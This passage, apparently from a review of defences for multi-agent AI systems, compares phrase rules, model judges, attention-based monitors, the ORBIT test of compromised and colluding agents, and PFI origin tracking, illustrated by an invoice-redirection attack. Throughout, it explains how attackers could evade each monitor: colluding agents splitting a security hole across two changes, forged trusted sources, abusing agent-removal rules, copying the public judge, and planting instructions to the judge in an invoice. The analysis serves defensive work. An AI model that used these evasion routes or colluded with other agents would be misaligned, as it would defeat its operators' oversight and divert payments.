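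Adding the phrase rules to Gemma caught no more attacks and caused 27 more false alarms. The rules are a blocklist, so this result is not evidence against whitelists.

Much of the difference between the two models came from how they used the scoring scale. Gosmar and Dahl used half of the messages to choose a lower threshold for Qwen3 and tested it on the other half. Qwen3 then caught 68.9% of the attacks instead of 39.7%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. A company should therefore set the threshold for each model separately, using its own messages.

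Gemma caught every easy attack, 146 of 185 medium ones and 93 of 135 hard ones. It did worst on false or invented statements, catching 68 of 100. The attack on invoice 1042 is a false statement that is harder to spot than most. A model's training data may contradict a claim that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall, but it would not show that account B is wrong. Gosmar and Dahl suggest letting a sentinel look up claims in trusted sources, but they did not test this. If the source were the supplier register, the lookup would repeat the whitelist's check on values, which ordinary code can do faster and more reliably.

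Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 were malicious, Gemma would flag about 115 of every 1,000 messages at these rates, and on average fewer than one of those would be an attack. The false alarm rate in ordinary use might be lower, because Gosmar and Dahl included difficult harmless messages, such as quotations of attacks.

The behaviour checks had the same problem in a separate test on 100 longer conversations. They caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations but also flagged all 25 in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

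Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, while the phrase rules took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that on such hardware the model is too slow to check interactive messages before delivery. They also tried letting two of the more precise rules flag messages without consulting Gemma. This gave the same results as Gemma alone, and 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed the model.

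### Measuring attention instead of asking for a verdict

*To trust or not to trust* (He et al.) judges a message by measuring how a language model processes it. The model calculates attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next step. Parts of the model called heads calculate separate sets of weights in parallel. The paper uses Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

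The method works as follows:

1. The monitor gives Llama the message, the task, the earlier messages and a description of a normal agent.
2. For each head h in layer l, it takes the attention weights α₁ to αₙ on the message's n tokens and calculates their geometric mean, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).
3. It averages the results over the layers, which leaves one number for each of the 32 heads.
4. Six simple statistical models use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
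5. The monitor blocks the message if any of the six probabilities is above its threshold.

He and colleagues trained the statistical models on more than 20,000 messages, each either harmless or containing exactly one of the six faults. They then tested the monitor against the agent-in-the-middle attack on four sets of tasks and three communication structures, with agents that also ran Llama-3.1-8B. The monitor flagged 79.5% to 87.1% of the attacker's messages. With the monitor in place, the attack's success rate fell from 73.5–94.6% to 14.1–24.8%.

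Asking a model directly to rate the six faults worked less well, catching 52.9% to 67.7% of the attacker's messages, and took an average of 11.7 seconds per message, compared with 0.4 seconds for the attention method. The attention method needs access to the judge's internal weights, but not the agents'. With GPT-4o agents and Llama still as the judge, the attack's success rate on physics questions fell from 89.7% to 15.9%.

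The monitor also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages when there was no attack and the system answered correctly. The paper's text reports a loss of accuracy below 2%, but in its results the error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

He and colleagues tested only the version of the attack that makes a system refuse to answer. A warning that a physics question is too dangerous is out of place, which probably makes it easier to detect. A message with a changed account number is relevant, clear and well written, so only the test for false statements, the weakest of the six, could catch it. On the training data, that test caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search, but that model is unlikely to find a supplier's bank details.

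They also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0.8% and 2.5%, and the system removed no agents when there was no attack. But in an interception attack, the removed agent is honest, and the attacker has influenced or forged its messages. An attacker could use this rule to get the planner removed and stop all payments. An attacker who altered one payment in a hundred would keep the agent's share of flagged messages far below the 80% limit.

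The researchers did not test attackers who know about the defence. They argue that such attackers would need access to the monitor to practise against it. But the judge is a publicly available model and the researchers released their data and code, so an attacker could probably build a close copy.

When Yan and colleagues had a language model inspect messages between agents, it flagged most of the overt agent-in-the-middle messages but missed most of the subtler alterations.

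### Judges against compromised and colluding agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares defences under the same conditions. Its test framework, also called ORBIT, lets researchers change the attack, the defence or the communication structure while keeping everything else the same.

In the most relevant test, several GPT-5.4 agents repaired separate faults in the same software at the same time. In one attack, a single compromised agent did its repair and secretly added a security hole. In the other, two colluding agents each made a change that was harmless alone, but the two changes together created a security hole.

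A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, rated how suspicious each message and tool call was on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more. One version of the judge saw only the current action, and another also saw the same agent's earlier messages. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in 50 tasks.

| Defence | Compromised agent | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
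| Security warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Judge that sees one action at a time | 12% | 30% |
| Judge that also sees the agent's history | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarises all tool results | 48% | 24% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, so none of the defences measurably reduced collusion. The attack is another case of permitted steps that cause harm only in combination, and even the judge with a history kept a separate one for each agent, so it never compared the two halves. A judge that reviewed all the changes together might find the hole, but Hagag and colleagues did not test one.

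The judge that saw one action at a time wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 harmless tasks (28%). The agents usually found another way to do the work. They repaired 52.0% of the faults with the judge and 55.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that pays invoices would find it harder to work around a wrongful block, because each invoice has only one correct account and amount.

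Raising the blocking threshold to 0.9 cut wrongful blocks from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%. The right threshold for an operator depends on how much harm a missed attack would cause.

ORBIT tested model judges but not a whitelist, and its attackers controlled agents instead of intercepting messages. The attacks followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they would against an attacker who adapts. A whitelist of tools would probably have allowed both attacks, since editing code was the agents' job.

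The summarising defence keeps untrusted text away from the agent that uses the tools. But the summaries lost useful detail, and the share of faults repaired in harmless tasks fell by 9.2 percentage points. A false fact can also survive in a summary, and the agent then has no record of where it came from.

### Labelling data by origin

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, keep that record. Their system, PFI, divides the work between a trusted agent, which may use every tool, and an untrusted agent, which may use few or none. Ordinary software passes data between them:

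1. The trusted agent receives the user's request and calls a tool.
2. The software checks the source of the result against a policy. If the policy doesn't list the source as trusted, the software stores the data in a table and gives the trusted agent only an identifier, such as "#DATA0".
3. If the trusted agent needs a detail from the data, it asks the untrusted agent for specific fields, such as a date and a place. The untrusted agent reads the full text.
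4. The software stores the answer under a new identifier, together with the origin labels of everything the untrusted agent read.
5. The trusted agent can use an identifier in a tool call. If the untrusted agent may make the same call, the software fills in the real value and runs it. Otherwise, it shows the user the value, its source and its intended use, and waits for approval.

The user must also approve any final answer that contains untrusted data, and any request by the trusted agent to follow instructions in that data, such as an installation guide.

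Let L(x) be the set of untrusted sources behind a piece of data x. If the untrusted agent reads x₁ to xₙ and writes y, then

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

A call to tool t with argument a runs without approval only if

L(a) = ∅ or t ∈ U,

where U is the set of calls that the untrusted agent may make. The rule depends only on labels, so more persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker get past it. It also covers false data that contains no instruction, such as a changed account number.

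At the invoice company, an emailed invoice is untrusted, and so is any account number an agent copies from it. PFI would ask a person to approve every payment based on such an invoice. The company could avoid these approvals by taking the account number from its supplier register and the amount from the purchase order, if it trusts both records.

However, the supplier number that selects the register entry still comes from the invoice. If the policy treats every result from the register as trusted, an attacker can change that number and redirect the payment to another listed supplier without triggering an alert. PFI also lets developers mark a tool as "transparent", so its output inherits the labels of its input. The software would then detect that untrusted data had chosen the account, but it would again ask about every payment.

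### What origin tracking costs

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks also used to test Progent and ToolFence. They added attacks with false data, such as phishing links, to the usual attacks with planted instructions.

| Model | Tasks completed without → with PFI | Tasks in which an attack succeeded without → with PFI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% → 61.9% | 81.4% → 0% |
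| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% → 48.5% | 63.9% → 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% → 64.9% | 39.2% → 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9% → 47.4% | 47.4% → 0% |

The zeros depend partly on the user, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI raised an alert. A user who approved the alert without reading it could still let the attack through. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for a system that raised one for every tool call.

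Both the labels and the separation of the two agents matter. For comparison, Kim and colleagues hid untrusted text behind identifiers but turned off the alerts. Planted instructions still failed, but false data got through.

PFI reduced the share of tasks completed by 15 to 20 percentage points. The models tested were all from 2024, so newer ones may show a smaller drop. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the agents could finish only without PFI. In 76% of them, the trusted agent used an identifier incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. On AgentDojo, PFI also increased the average time per task from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds and the cost of running the models by 88%.

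### Paraphrases and other organisations

PFI assumes that everything the untrusted agent read contributed to its answer, because anything a model reads can affect what it writes. A paraphrase therefore keeps the labels of the original text.

This is safe, but the labels accumulate. If an agent condenses twenty invoices into a daily list, every amount on the list is labeled with all twenty origins, and one untrusted invoice makes the whole list untrusted. PFI limits the problem by starting each untrusted agent with an empty history. The company could also have a separate agent read each invoice, but it would pay for more model calls.

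A user can remove the protection by choosing to trust a source permanently. The policy in Kim and colleagues' tests already marked some websites as trusted, including the BBC's. If an attacker could substitute a forged page, as Zhao and Cui did with the BBC's site, PFI would treat the forgery as trusted. Origin labels therefore need the same proof of identity as messages.

Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who plants data in outside sources, not one who controls the link between agents. If a company sent PFI's identifiers over a network, an attacker on the link could swap one identifier for another as easily as one account number for another. To prevent this, the sender would have to sign the identifiers and their labels along with the rest of the message.

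PFI's labels also do not carry over to another organisation, because its table of identifiers exists only inside one system. Another company would receive the text without its history. The receiver's simplest rule is to treat everything from outside as untrusted, which is PFI's default for tool results. This is safe but discards useful distinctions, such as whether a supplier's agent took a price from a signed contract or from a website.

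The supplier could instead send signed labels, but these can still be wrong. The two companies would also have to agree on what "trusted" means, and a detailed label might reveal the supplier's own sources. If the data later came back, the first company should treat it as untrusted unless it matched the company's own copy.

### How the three methods compare

| | Whitelist | Model judge | Origin tracking |
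|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Only listed routes, fields, values and calls get through | Nothing in any single case, only an estimated detection rate | Untrusted data cannot decide a sensitive argument without approval |
| What it misses | False content in a permitted form | Attacks that look like ordinary work, and harm divided between agents | False data from a trusted source or with a user's approval |
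| What it costs | Upkeep of the list, and blocks on unusual honest requests | False alarms, delay and model fees | Fewer completed tasks, more approvals and extra model calls |

The guarantees for whitelists and origin tracking hold only if the monitor meets Anderson's three requirements and nobody can forge a sender or a label. A model judge cannot meet all three, because nobody can test it completely.

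If a company uses a judge with a whitelist, the judge should be able to block more than the whitelist does, but not override the whitelist's blocks. An attacker who fools the judge then gains nothing beyond what the whitelist already permits. The invoice company's messages contain only numbers, so a judge would have almost nothing to assess unless it could also read the original invoice. But an attacker may have written instructions to the judge in that invoice.
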